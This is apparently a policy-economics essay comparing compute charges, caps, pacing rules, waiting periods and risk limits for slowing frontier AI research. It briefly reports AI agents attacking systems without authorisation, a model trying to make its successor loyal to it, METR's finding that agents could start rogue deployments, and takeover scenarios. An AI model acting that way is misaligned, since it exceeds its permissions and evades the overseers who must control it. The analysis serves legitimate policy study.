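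Weitzman found that charges gain an advantage over caps when many producers have independent costs, because producers that can cut cheaply then cut more and the rest cut less. This advantage disappears if all their costs move together. Frontier developers are few, use similar chips and read one another's papers, so a discovery that raises the value of compute for one is likely to raise it for all.

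However, not knowing how bad an AI catastrophe would be does not by itself favour a cap. Uncertainty about benefits drops out of the formula unless it is related to costs. Uncertainty about where the threshold lies can even favour a charge. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 units, each extra unit in that range adds the same one-in-a-hundred chance of crossing it. The expected harm per extra unit is then constant, as in the first row of the table, although the harm would come all at once.

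A cap's advantage is clearest once the government has some idea where the line is. If warning signs narrowed the range from 100 units to 10, each unit in that range would have a one-in-ten chance of crossing the line, and the curve would be steep again. Until then, the case for a cap depends more on the link between the value of compute and its danger, and on how quickly a government could correct a bad charge.

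### Mistakes that a government cannot correct

Weitzman conceded that the choice between a charge and a cap would not matter if planners could adjust continually and producers responded at once. Baumol and Oates proposed adjusting the charge every year or so, but a catastrophe between revisions could leave nobody able to make the next one.

Christiansen and Smith quote two critics of trial and error within environmental economics, Marc Roberts and Michael Spence, who in 1976 rejected the idea that a government can "feel out" the best policy by repeatedly revising it. In Christiansen and Smith's own model, firms must commit to equipment before they know what cuts will cost, so by the time the government revises the tax, part of their response is already fixed.

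Baumol and Oates soon qualified their own proposal. Their 1975 paper *The Instruments for Environmental Policy* distinguishes pollution that harms people while it is being emitted, such as smoke, from pollution that accumulates, such as mercury or the pesticide DDT. Cutting emissions of an accumulating poison only slows the damage, so they saw a strong case for banning it outright. Much of what R&D compute produces also accumulates. If developers do too much research in one year, the methods they discover and the models they train will still exist the next year, however much the charge has risen. But defences accumulate too, so slowing AI research can be worthwhile even if the research never stops.

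Oates and Baumol also discussed emergencies, such as when still weather traps smoke over a city and the air can become dangerous within days. Nobody can accurately predict how, or how quickly, polluters will respond to a higher charge. Direct controls, such as a ban on burning rubbish or limits on driving, may be necessary "to avoid a real catastrophe". These controls are unlikely to cut pollution at the lowest cost, but if officials enforce them well, they achieve the required cut with little uncertainty. Oates and Baumol thought this certainty mattered most when threats are grave and time is short.

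They were generally unenthusiastic about direct controls. American agencies had often lacked the staff or the will to enforce them, and carmakers had bargained with legislators at length over exhaust standards. Where there was time to adjust a charge, they still found the case for charges "a very compelling one". They did see a possible role for controls in industries with a few large firms, which might pass a tax on to customers without much changing how they produce. AI developers fit that description better than a city's factories do.

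Defenders of an adjustable charge can reply that the target is set on something the government can observe before a disaster. If R&D compute grows too fast for one year, the result is not yet a catastrophe, just as one low oxygen reading does not mean a river is dead. The government can see that the target was missed and raise the charge while the danger is still some way off.

The faster compute grows, the further it must be from the dangerous level for the government to have time to correct a mistaken charge. Suppose that danger begins at three times today's R&D compute and that the target is growth of 50% a year, but the first charge is so low that compute grows by 90%. If the government corrects the charge after a year, developers reach the dangerous level after about 2.1 years instead of 2.7, about seven months sooner. If danger begins at 1.8 times today's compute, they reach it after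 eleven months, before the correction. Meeting the target would have delayed them by only about six months, because a limit on growth can only postpone reaching that level, while a limit on the amount of compute can prevent it.

The reply therefore fails if the danger arrives before the charge can be adjusted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a group of OpenAI's AI agents that had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet. If he is right, an official who reviews a charge once a year might have no chance to correct it in time.

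The reply also fails if the observable stops tracking the danger, for example because algorithmic progress makes the same compute far more productive. This doesn't favor capping compute instead, because developers could stay within the cap and still become dangerous. A cap removes uncertainty about how developers will respond to a price, but not about what they can build with the compute they keep.

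### Limits on how developers use their compute

The strictest proposals would cap the danger more directly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict dangerous research and the scale of AI training, while leaving people free to use today's safe applications. In 2026, the AI Futures Project set out a series of options for regulation within the United States, starting with a temporary pause on improving frontier models.

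The pause would be simple to define. The government would require developers to use their compute only for external inference, or running existing models for outside customers, and to leave the rest idle. Auditors would not need to judge which research was dangerous. Developers could still stockpile training data and keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, but they could not train a new frontier model. The AI Futures Project sees the pause as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

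The AI Futures Project's second option would require developers to use at least 70% of their compute for external inference and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Developers might evade the inference requirement through outside customers, for instance by having another company generate training data and then buying it back. The project would therefore forbid developers to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on their customers' data.

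The floor for safety research depends on publication because regulators would find it very hard to tell safety research from capabilities research. If a developer used the compute reserved for safety to improve its models, it would bear the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. Too much openness could make the research less useful, since developers would keep their best methods out of any experiment they had to publish. The AI Futures Project would start with a floor of perhaps 5%, low enough to do little harm if developers misused all of it, and raise it once the rules worked. When it models the full 25%, it assumes the safety research would still advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on capabilities would.

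The government would adjust both floors in response to measured capabilities, so this is Baumol and Oates's feedback procedure with a quota instead of the charge. The objection about irreversible mistakes applies here too, because the first floors might be too low and the measurements might come too late. Only the pause avoids trial and error, and it does so only until training resumes.

The floors remove one source of error. Under a charge, the official has to guess how much compute developers will give up and how much that will slow their models. With floors, the official can check how much compute they give up and has to guess only the effect on their models. If the floors turn out to be too low, the official can raise them without waiting to see whether developers respond to a new price.

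A floor set as a percentage does not cap the amount of R&D compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of compute that developers use for capabilities research. They estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration driven by AI improving AI, by a year. Capabilities research takes 64% of a company's compute in their sample breakdown, so the limit would cut research compute by about three quarters at first. If the company then doubled its total compute every year, its research compute would return to the original amount in a little over two years. A government that wanted to hold R&D compute down would have to keep lowering the percentage or set the limit in chip-hours.

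The AI Futures Project acknowledges another weakness of fixed percentages. Most of the delay they produce comes while models are still relatively weak, but delay is more useful later, when the risks are greater and the models can help with safety research. A fixed charge would have the same problem unless the government raised it as capabilities grew.

Its third option, an alternative to the floors, slows progress later on. Developers could use AI in their own research only if the model had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. The more AI sped up research, the more developers would lose by working with an old model. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself may therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect. The rule would also delay the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage research on its successor, and the public would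 normally get to use a model before its developer could use it for research.

An age rule is harder to audit than a count of chip-hours, because someone must decide which uses of a model amount to AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible after some iteration. Its eventual ideal is a limit on estimated risk. It lists taxes among the possible ways to influence developers but does not recommend a tax.

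### Waiting periods

In a September essay, Amodei argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently or deceive anyone very well, so researchers could not have learned much about those dangers from them. Models in 2026 can do both, Amodei wrote, and slowing down to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking global coordination.

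The November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), is more specific. It rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but calls for a law with "speed limits" on AI that improves AI. After training a new frontier model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it for internal AI research. The wait resembles the nine-month rule but is much shorter.

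Anthropic is trying a weaker version of such a limit on itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is almost speechless. Anthropic has also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment.

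These limits seem to gain little time. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are longer than the waits, presumably because each new AI model has to wait in turn. But they are well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for, because developers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

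Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, considers Amodei's November essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. Amodei calls the six-week training delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company that delays training by six weeks can lose a good part of its lead while hardly affecting the industry, because its rivals do not stop.

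Oates and Baumol had a similar view of voluntary restraint. They thought appeals to conscience can work well in a short emergency. If 70% or 80% of drivers stay at home during a smog alert, for example, the air may clear. But such appeals fail where everyone must cooperate, as in a wartime blackout, when one uncovered light can endanger a whole town. Pacing is closer to the blackout if a single developer can cause the catastrophe. A legal limit would at least bind every developer within the country.

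A government could make these measures much tighter, so their small effect does not count against quantity limits in general. But it shows that a precise limit can have little effect if it applies to something developers can easily do without. A 60-day wait is easy to state and verify, but finding out what it achieves requires modeling the whole research process. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown would be necessary to make the risk very small, and wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China.

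### A charge with a limit behind it

A government can also use both a charge and a ceiling. Oates and Baumol noticed that policymakers who liked charges usually wanted a ceiling on each polluter's emissions as well. They found good reasons for the combination, although they called it a "strange mongrel" at first sight. The charge produces most of the cuts at low cost, and the ceiling stops emissions from reaching a dangerous level if the charge turns out to be too low.

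They illustrated this with a city whose air quality depends on emissions and on chance factors such as wind strength. The authority has promised never to let air quality fall below a certain level. It could set a charge high enough to keep that promise even on the stillest day, but on ordinary days firms would then make expensive, unnecessary emissions cuts. With a lower charge, it would have to order temporary cuts whenever the wind dropped. Raising the charge makes the everyday cuts more expensive and the emergency orders rarer, and the best charge minimizes their combined net cost.

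The same combination works in the earlier example with a threshold at 140 units. Suppose the government imposes a charge of 60 and forbids developers to use more than 140 units. When cuts are expensive, the limit holds developers to 140 units. When cuts are cheap, the charge leads them to cut 80 units instead of 60, for a net gain of 200. On average, the combination does 100 better than the cap alone, while the charge alone did 1,200 worse.

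In 1976 Roberts and Spence proved a more general result about combining permits with a tax, but their scheme does not set a hard limit. As Cropper and Oates describe it, the regulator issues tradable permits and pays a subsidy to firms that cut more than their permits require. Firms that find cutting too expensive can exceed their permits by paying a tax, which Cropper and Oates call an "escape hatch". The permit price therefore stays between the subsidy and the tax. With suitable rates, the scheme is better on average than permits or a tax alone, because it helps society avoid very expensive cuts without missing very cheap ones.

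Letting developers exceed the cap for a fee works badly when the harm could be catastrophic. If developers in the example could exceed 140 units by paying 70 for each extra one, they would use 10 more units when cuts were expensive. That would save 750 on cuts and do 2,000 of harm. A fee of 200 would stop them, but the government would need to know the harm per unit to choose that figure, and it was trying to avoid needing to know that.

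The government could instead make the fee prohibitive, which turns the total number of permits into a hard limit. Below the limit, the subsidy gives a developer the same incentive as a charge, because each extra unit of compute means giving up a payment. A charge combined with a hard limit is therefore an extreme version of Roberts and Spence's scheme, except that developers pay the government. Charging developers is probably better than subsidizing them, since Cropper and Oates warn that subsidies raise profits and can attract more firms into a polluting industry.

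Calero already combines a tax on R&D compute with a cap just above it. Enforcing both need not cost much more than enforcing one, because the auditors who measure compute for the tax can also check the cap. Deciding where to set the cap is harder. Oates and Baumol recommended the combination for cases in which the danger point is "fairly well known", and with smog, doctors could study earlier episodes. If AI becomes dangerous at 120 units, a cap of 140 would allow the catastrophe, and regulators can't tell whether a cap is low enough without estimating the risk.

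## The case for estimating the risk after all

Compute is only a proxy for danger, so some people conclude that regulators should estimate the danger itself, however roughly. The AI Futures Project would have outside assessors estimate the risk each company creates, and would cap that risk by law. A few economists use the value that governments already place on a human life to work out how much a country should spend on making AI safer.

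### One percent a month

Under the AI Futures Project's risk limit, several independent assessors would have the same access to a company's systems as its employees. Each would estimate the chance that the company's operations over a coming period lead to an existential catastrophe, such as an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, with the same weights for every company, and forbid companies to exceed a limit such as 1% a month.

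The project gives the assumptions behind the 1% but not the calculation. It assumes that AI at full speed would take 18 months to get from automating all coding to outperforming the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task, and that this period would carry a 75% chance of takeover. With the limit in place, the chance might fall to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Three companies are at the frontier.

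Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries the same independent risk p, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − p)^54. For that chance to be 60%, p must be 0.94%, which rounds to the project's figure. A total risk of 75% corresponds to 2.5% a month, so each company would have to cut its monthly risk by nearly two thirds to reach 0.94%.

But the transition would take 18 months at full speed, and the limit would presumably slow it down. The project estimates that the United States can gain at most about a year by acting alone. If the companies take 30 months, 1% a month is too generous.

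| Length of transition | Company-months | Monthly risk that gives a 40% total | Total risk at 1% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 54 | 0.94% | 42% |
| 30 months | 90 | 0.57% | 60% |

Under a monthly limit, the total risk grows the longer companies take and the more of them reach the frontier. A fourth company would raise the 18-month total from 42% to 52%. A government that wanted to limit the total would need to set a risk budget for the whole transition and divide it among the companies. The project offers its numbers only as an example. It expects the early months to be safer than the later ones, so the legal monthly maximum would have to be above the average.

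All of these figures are far higher than other industries allow. The project points out that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The proposed limit of 1% a month is about one in 73,000 per hour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. An AI company that ran at the proposed limit for a year would have an 11% chance of causing a takeover. The project chose the limit to match what it thinks the United States could achieve alone, and would adjust it as China regulated or sped up.

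The main attraction of a risk limit is that it rewards companies for working more safely as well as more slowly. Suppose a developer can train a model with one million chip-hours, or train an equally capable one with ten million using a method that keeps the model's reasoning readable to people. At $2.50 a chip-hour, a charge on compute would be $2.5 million for the first method and $25 million for the second. A cap on compute would also discourage the safer method, while a risk limit might make it the only legal option.

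The project also gives the example of a company that catches its model trying to make its successor loyal to that model. The company should stop using the model, but a general slowdown does not require it to. A risk limit would give the company a reason to stop, and to pay for expensive monitoring or put a named person in charge of shutting models down. The limit would also let a company with strong evidence of safety move faster, leaving more time to use capable models for safety research.

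### Who would do the estimating

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot by an organisation that evaluates AI models, is the closest thing so far to such an assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It did not put a probability on this.

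METR acknowledges its dependence on the companies. Any of them could have left the pilot without the public finding out, and they could redact non-public information about themselves. METR sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A legal mandate would prevent the companies from leaving, but it would also give them much more reason to pressure the assessors, since an unfavourable risk estimate could stop a training run.

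Companies have not supplied numbers either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 0% on whether it states the risk it will tolerate as a numerical probability and severity. Ziosi and colleagues explain that developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which trigger certain precautions once a model can do some dangerous thing. Such a threshold shows that harm is possible but leaves out much of what determines how likely it is, such as who might attack and what defences they would face.

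Even risk estimates given in words rather than numbers cause disputes. In February 2026 Anthropic published an argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with access to some non-public material and, in the original version of its review, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported that conclusion. This is some evidence that outside assessors can usefully check a company's reasoning, but not that they could tell a monthly risk of 0.5% from one of 2%.

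Experience would correct assessors' estimates only slowly. If three companies each ran a 1% monthly risk for six months, there would be an 83% chance that nothing happened. If nothing did, an assessor who had said 1% and one who had said 0.01% would look about equally accurate. Near misses would help, but assessors would disagree about how close each one had come to causing harm.

Averaging does not remove the disagreement. Suppose three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.01%, 0.1% and 3%. The average is 1.04%, so the company breaks the law, although two of the three think it is far below the limit. Replacing the third assessor with one who agrees with the first lowers the average to 0.04%, so whoever appoints the assessors has a great deal of power over the result.

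The AI Futures Project concedes much of this. It warns that a government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder to do with a rule about compute, and that a poor version of the scheme could displace cruder rules that are harder for companies to game. Assessors who look only a few months ahead may also give companies little reason to do long-term safety research. It is also unclear what assessors should estimate. Governments may lose the power to intervene long before a billion people are dead, but an earlier sign of takeover, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, is harder to agree on.

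### Ten million dollars a life

Economists have a different way to turn a rough risk estimate into policy. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a typical American with income y who spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. At the end of a period, an AI catastrophe kills everyone with probability δ(x). Otherwise the person goes on to enjoy a remaining life worth V. The person chooses x to maximise

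u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV

where u is the satisfaction from consumption and β discounts the future. The best x is the point at which giving up another dollar of consumption hurts exactly as much as the extra chance of survival is worth. Jones assumes that risk falls with spending according to

δ(x) = δ₀(1 − φ + φe^(−αx))

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and α reflects how quickly spending removes it. In the baseline, the initial risk is 1% over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove a quarter of it. The baseline values a life at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use for safety rules, and gives no weight to future generations.

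On these inputs, the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years to lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The figure is this high because, at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than American GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people.

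Changing one input at a time moves the answer a good deal.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Money can remove at most 80% of the risk | 20.8% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
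| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

The best amount to spend does not always rise as spending becomes more effective. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the country can get most of the benefit by spending less than that.

The model justifies no spending if the initial risk is 0.1%, or if it is 1% but money could remove only a tenth of it, because even the first dollar would buy too little safety. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave median estimates for 2030 of 0.08% under slow progress and 1% under rapid progress. If these are used as the model's initial risks, the first justifies spending nothing and the second justifies spending 15.8% of GDP, although the experts were judging a shorter period and a catastrophe that might kill only a tenth of humanity.

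Justified spending is less sensitive to the risk estimate when the risk is higher. Solving Jones's equation for an initial risk of 10% instead of 1% raises it only by a factor of two and a half, to about 40% of GDP. Whether the risk is 1% or 10% therefore matters less for policy than whether it is 0.1% or 1%, which determines whether to do anything.

Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly drawn inputs. The average result was 8.1% of GDP. About a third of the runs gave zero, and 65% gave at least 1%, which for the United States would be more than $310 billion a year. The results depend on the ranges Jones chose. Raising the highest possible initial risk from 2% to 10% raises the average to 20.7%. Jones told Stanford's business school that he could not give an exact figure, but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson 2026).

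Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending on prevention, without giving special weight to future generations. They see this as an advantage because a democratic government could not adopt a policy that required extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, admires the boldness of Jones's paper but doubts its comparison with Covid. Covid's deaths and the cost of avoiding them were fairly clear, while AI risk is more speculative and what to spend the money on is less obvious. Jones takes the idea that the risk is serious from surveys of AI researchers, which can be skewed by framing effects and overconfidence.

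Lashkari also objects that Jones treats spending on safety as separate from the speed of AI development, when most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both. In Jones's model, AI arrives on schedule and the only cost of safety is the money spent on it. A slowdown would instead delay the benefits of AI, and α would have to measure how much a delay improves safety. Nobody has measured that, and Jones had to assume even the effectiveness of ordinary safety spending.

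The model gives a total budget for safety but not a tax rate, because a charge on compute depends on how much risk one more chip-hour adds. Jones ends by asking, without answering, whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on, to pay for safety research.

### The damage estimate inside a target

People who favour estimating the risk can object to Baumol and Oates that choosing a target already puts an implicit value on the harm. Suppose a government limits the growth of R&D compute to 50% a year. Tightening the limit to 40% would cost the country $20 billion, and the government decides against it. If the tighter limit would have lowered the chance of catastrophe by one in a thousand, the government has in effect valued the catastrophe at less than $20 trillion. That is less than $2,500 for each of the eight billion people alive, a figure few legislators would vote for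 if they saw it written down.

The same reasoning applies to any target. Suppose one more step would cost c and lower the probability of a catastrophe by Δp. A government that refuses the step acts as though the damage from the catastrophe, H, satisfies Δp × H < c. If it took the previous step, it acted as though the expected benefit of that step exceeded its cost. Every target therefore implies an estimate of the damage, even if nobody has made one explicitly.

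Baumol and Oates could accept all of this, since they knew that the charge measures what the last cut cost. But the target limits only the product of Δp, the reduction in risk, and H, the harm from a catastrophe, so legislators can agree on a 50% target without agreeing on either factor. A legislator who thinks the tighter limit would lower the risk by one in a million could reject it and still value the catastrophe at nearly $20,000 trillion, or $2.5 million a person.

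A government that follows Jones would first estimate the harm and then derive the policy from it, while Baumol and Oates would choose the policy first, see what it costs, and revise it if the cost seems out of proportion. They point out that nearly all public goods raise the same difficulty. No market price shows how much schooling a community should provide, so voters or their representatives decide, and the result is at best a rough approximation. Baumol and Oates thought a community could reach such a decision about its river long before anyone could calculate the damage.

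Climate economists have had almost the same argument. The American government has long used the social cost of carbon, a dollar estimate of the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. *A near-term to net zero alternative to the social cost of carbon* (Kaufman, Barron and colleagues, 2020) proposes choosing a date for net zero emissions and a path towards it, then estimating the carbon price needed to stay on that path. For net zero by 2050, it estimates prices of $34 to $64 a ton in 2025. Policymakers would update the target, the path and the price periodically, according to a summary by Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. Kaufman told State of the Planet (2020), a Columbia news site, that climate risks are "far too complex for credible comprehensive damage estimates".

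Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz also prefer to start from a target. According to the Harvard Environmental Economics Program's summary, they argue that the standard models of climate damage produce carbon prices far too low to limit warming to 1.5 or 2 degrees. This argument can persuade only someone who already trusts the temperature limit more than the models.

Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2021) defend the social cost of carbon. They argue that a price derived from a target is only as stable as the politics behind it, since the first Trump administration had no target for net zero and its price would have been zero. They also argue that starting from a target does not avoid uncertainty. Published estimates of the carbon price needed to limit warming to 1.5 degrees run from $135 to $5,500 a ton, while the Biden administration's interim figures for the social cost of carbon ran only from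 $14 to $152.

The wide range of prices is less of a problem for Baumol and Oates, who would find the right charge by trying one and watching the result, without needing a model of technology in 2050. The political objection applies fully to their approach. But politics can distort estimates too. Aldy and colleagues describe how the Trump administration lowered the social cost of carbon by ignoring damage outside the United States and heavily discounting the future. They believe the attempt won little acceptance because it departed so far from standard economics. There is no comparable standard for judging estimates of AI risk.

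Neither side's case applies fully to AI. Aldy and colleagues can draw on research on crops, storms and deaths from heat, but there is no comparable body of evidence about AI takeover. Ziosi and colleagues say the lack of historical data makes it hard to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and warn that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision. Baumol and Oates relied on people's ability to tell whether a river was acceptable. Nobody can tell by observation whether 50% growth in R&D compute is tolerable, so a political judgement about it has to depend on somebody's estimate of the risk.

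This favours a compromise in which legislators choose the target but must publish what it implies. In the example, they would state that they had declined to spend $20 billion on a tighter limit, and how much that limit would have had to reduce the risk to be worth the money at various values of a life. They would not have to agree on a probability, but they could no longer claim that the target doesn't depend on one.

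### What a rough estimate can rule out

An estimate of the risk can be far too vague to set a tax and still show that some targets are unreasonable. Suppose a slowdown cost the United States 1% of one year's GDP, or about $860 a person. At $10 million a life, the slowdown would be worth the money if it lowered each American's risk of death by about one in 12,000.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts for 2030, the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity is 0.92 percentage points higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. That difference adds at least 0.09 points, or about one in 1,100, to the average person's risk of death. A slowdown that reduced the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of that difference would therefore be worth roughly 1% of GDP. Someone who accepts these forecasts and thinks a slowdown could do that much cannot reasonably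 reject one that costs about 0.1% of GDP.

The same figures can also show that a target is too strict. If the catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, removing the whole difference would be worth about 11% of a year's GDP, so a slowdown that cost a third of GDP would be excessive. If it killed everyone, removing the difference would be worth more than a year's GDP, and the same slowdown would no longer be excessive. A person who puts the added risk at one in a million, however it arises, should pay no more than $10 to avoid it and will find almost any slowdown too expensive.

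Rough estimates are much less useful for choosing between limits of 40% and 50%. The difference in risk between the two is probably small compared with the disagreement about the risk at either one, and a model like Jones's would support either limit, depending on the user's assumptions.

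## The case against any levy meant to slow AI

In 2026 several American economists and policy groups argued against any tax on AI's computing power. They were mostly responding to proposals meant to protect jobs or pay for a basic income, such as one from the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, and they say little about catastrophe. But many of their arguments would also apply to a charge on frontier developers' R&D compute.

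### Taxing steel

Economists have a standard objection to taxing firms' inputs. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, takes it from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed that a government should tax final consumption and leave production alone. Suppose a drug company can screen a batch of molecules with $100 of computing or $110 of laboratory work. A 20% tax on computing raises its cost to $120, so the company uses the laboratory, and the economy spends $10 more than it needed to. A tax on the finished drug would not affect this choice.

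Many industries use computing, so the distortion would spread across them. Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, adds that each firm passes the tax on to the next, so products with more stages of production bear more of it. Data centres are also capital, and Albrecht argues that a tax on capital lowers wages when owners can easily invest elsewhere. Korinek and Lockwood compare a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution", a line that both Albrecht and Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* quote with approval.

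The critics would rather tax consumption or profits. Gordon and Patel explain that a tax on a true windfall would not discourage the use of AI, because the investment behind the windfall would still be worth making.

This is a good argument about how to raise money, but Diamond and Mirrlees's result assumes that production does no uncompensated harm to outsiders. If training runs endanger other people, developers already use too much R&D compute, and a charge that changes their choices can be an improvement. Albrecht concedes that a compute tax would slow automation and might be sensible for someone who just wants less AI. A tax on windfall profits would not serve that purpose.

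The argument still counts against a tax on all computing, which would push the drug company back to laboratory work without making anyone safer. A charge on frontier R&D compute alone would avoid this, but Albrecht doubts that a law could separate that compute from the rest. Companies would relabel their computing to escape a narrow definition, and a broad one would cover everything with a processor. If the charge applied to only a few developers, auditors would have to separate research compute from compute used to serve customers only within those companies.

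A cap on R&D compute would have the same problems as a tax. Regulators would still have to distinguish R&D compute from other compute, and a developer short of permits would turn to expensive substitutes just as a taxed one would.

### A charge that raises little money

The conflict Gordon and Patel describe between raising money and slowing AI applies only to charges. Suppose developers start with 200 units of R&D compute and give up one unit for each dollar of the charge.

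| Charge per unit | Units left | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 140 | $8,400 |
| $100 | 100 | $10,000 |
| $150 | 50 | $7,500 |

A finance ministry that wanted as much money as possible would charge $100, whatever the target was. If the target was 140 units, developers would cut 40 units too many. If it was 50, they would cut 50 too few, and raising the charge enough to meet the target would reduce the ministry's revenue by a quarter. A legislature that had promised the money to displaced workers would find it hard to raise the charge.

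Under a standards-and-charges approach, the government sets the levy's rate solely to meet the target, regardless of how much revenue it raises. It should therefore avoid relying on that revenue. For example, it could return the money to the public in equal shares and tell people to expect the payments to shrink.

This also answers the common complaint that compute taxes would raise too little money. Michel calculates that even a 100% tax on a projected $1.4 trillion of AI spending would not cover the federal deficit, and Albrecht quotes Korinek's view that a compute tax would raise only "a little bit of money". Both points weaken the case for a tax that has to fund a basic income, but a pacing charge succeeds if it meets its target, even if it raises almost nothing.

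Albrecht also argues that the economic loss from a tax grows with the square of the rate, and this point is harder to dismiss. In the example, a $60 charge makes developers give up 60 units at a cost of $1,800, while a $120 charge makes them give up 120 units at a cost of $7,200. The loss comes from the cuts themselves, so a cap that forced the same cuts would cost at least as much.

### The price of a year's delay

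The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, puts AI's benefits first. American productivity often grew by more than 3% a year in the 1960s, but the Congressional Budget Office expects it to grow by only 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* argues that automation and AI are central to getting growth back towards its 1960s rate.

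If AI restored growth of 3%, a year's delay would leave output about 1.6% lower in every later year. Over ten years, ignoring growth and discounting, that adds up to about 16% of one year's GDP, or nearly $14,000 a person. At $10 million a life, the delay would be worth this much only if it lowered each American's risk of death by about one in 700. Even if the delay removed the entire 0.92-percentage-point difference in catastrophe risk between the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid and slow scenarios for 2030, it would be worth the money only if the catastrophe killed at least 15% of humanity.

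This is a much harder test than a slowdown that costs 1% of GDP once, and if the critics are right about growth, their case is strong. But the calculation assumes that slowing frontier development would delay the whole gain. The Reason Foundation itself stresses that technological change comes in small steps, as people retrain and find new uses for a tool. If so, most of the growth in the next few years could come from existing models, which people could keep using under a charge on R&D compute. The estimate could also be too low, since AI might raise growth well above 3%.

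Pacing may delay developers less than it seems to. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A steadier pace that avoided such setbacks might lose little time, although the setbacks could also have had causes that more time would not fix.

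Albrecht suggests that the right corrective tax on compute might be negative. Chip makers and developers learn from one another's work, and a technology that every industry uses leads to inventions that the technology's makers never get paid for. If an hour of R&D compute did outsiders $2 of expected harm and $3 of good, the government should subsidise it by $1. Albrecht does not recommend a subsidy, because nobody knows how to set one well. Albrecht also distrusts arguments from externalities in general, because once people can assert any externality they like, the debate becomes a contest between claims that AI is wonderful and claims that it will kill everyone.

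That is a fair description of part of the debate, and the other critics are just as sceptical about harm. The Reason Foundation says that "computing is not a vice" and calls the predictions behind compute taxes oversimplified and overconfident. ITIF estimates that at most 8% of jobs are at high risk of automation. Both are responding to fears about employment, but a sceptic can make the same argument about AI takeover, because the evidence for it also consists largely of forecasts. Baumol and Oates themselves wanted to reserve their method for harms that were large and unambiguous.

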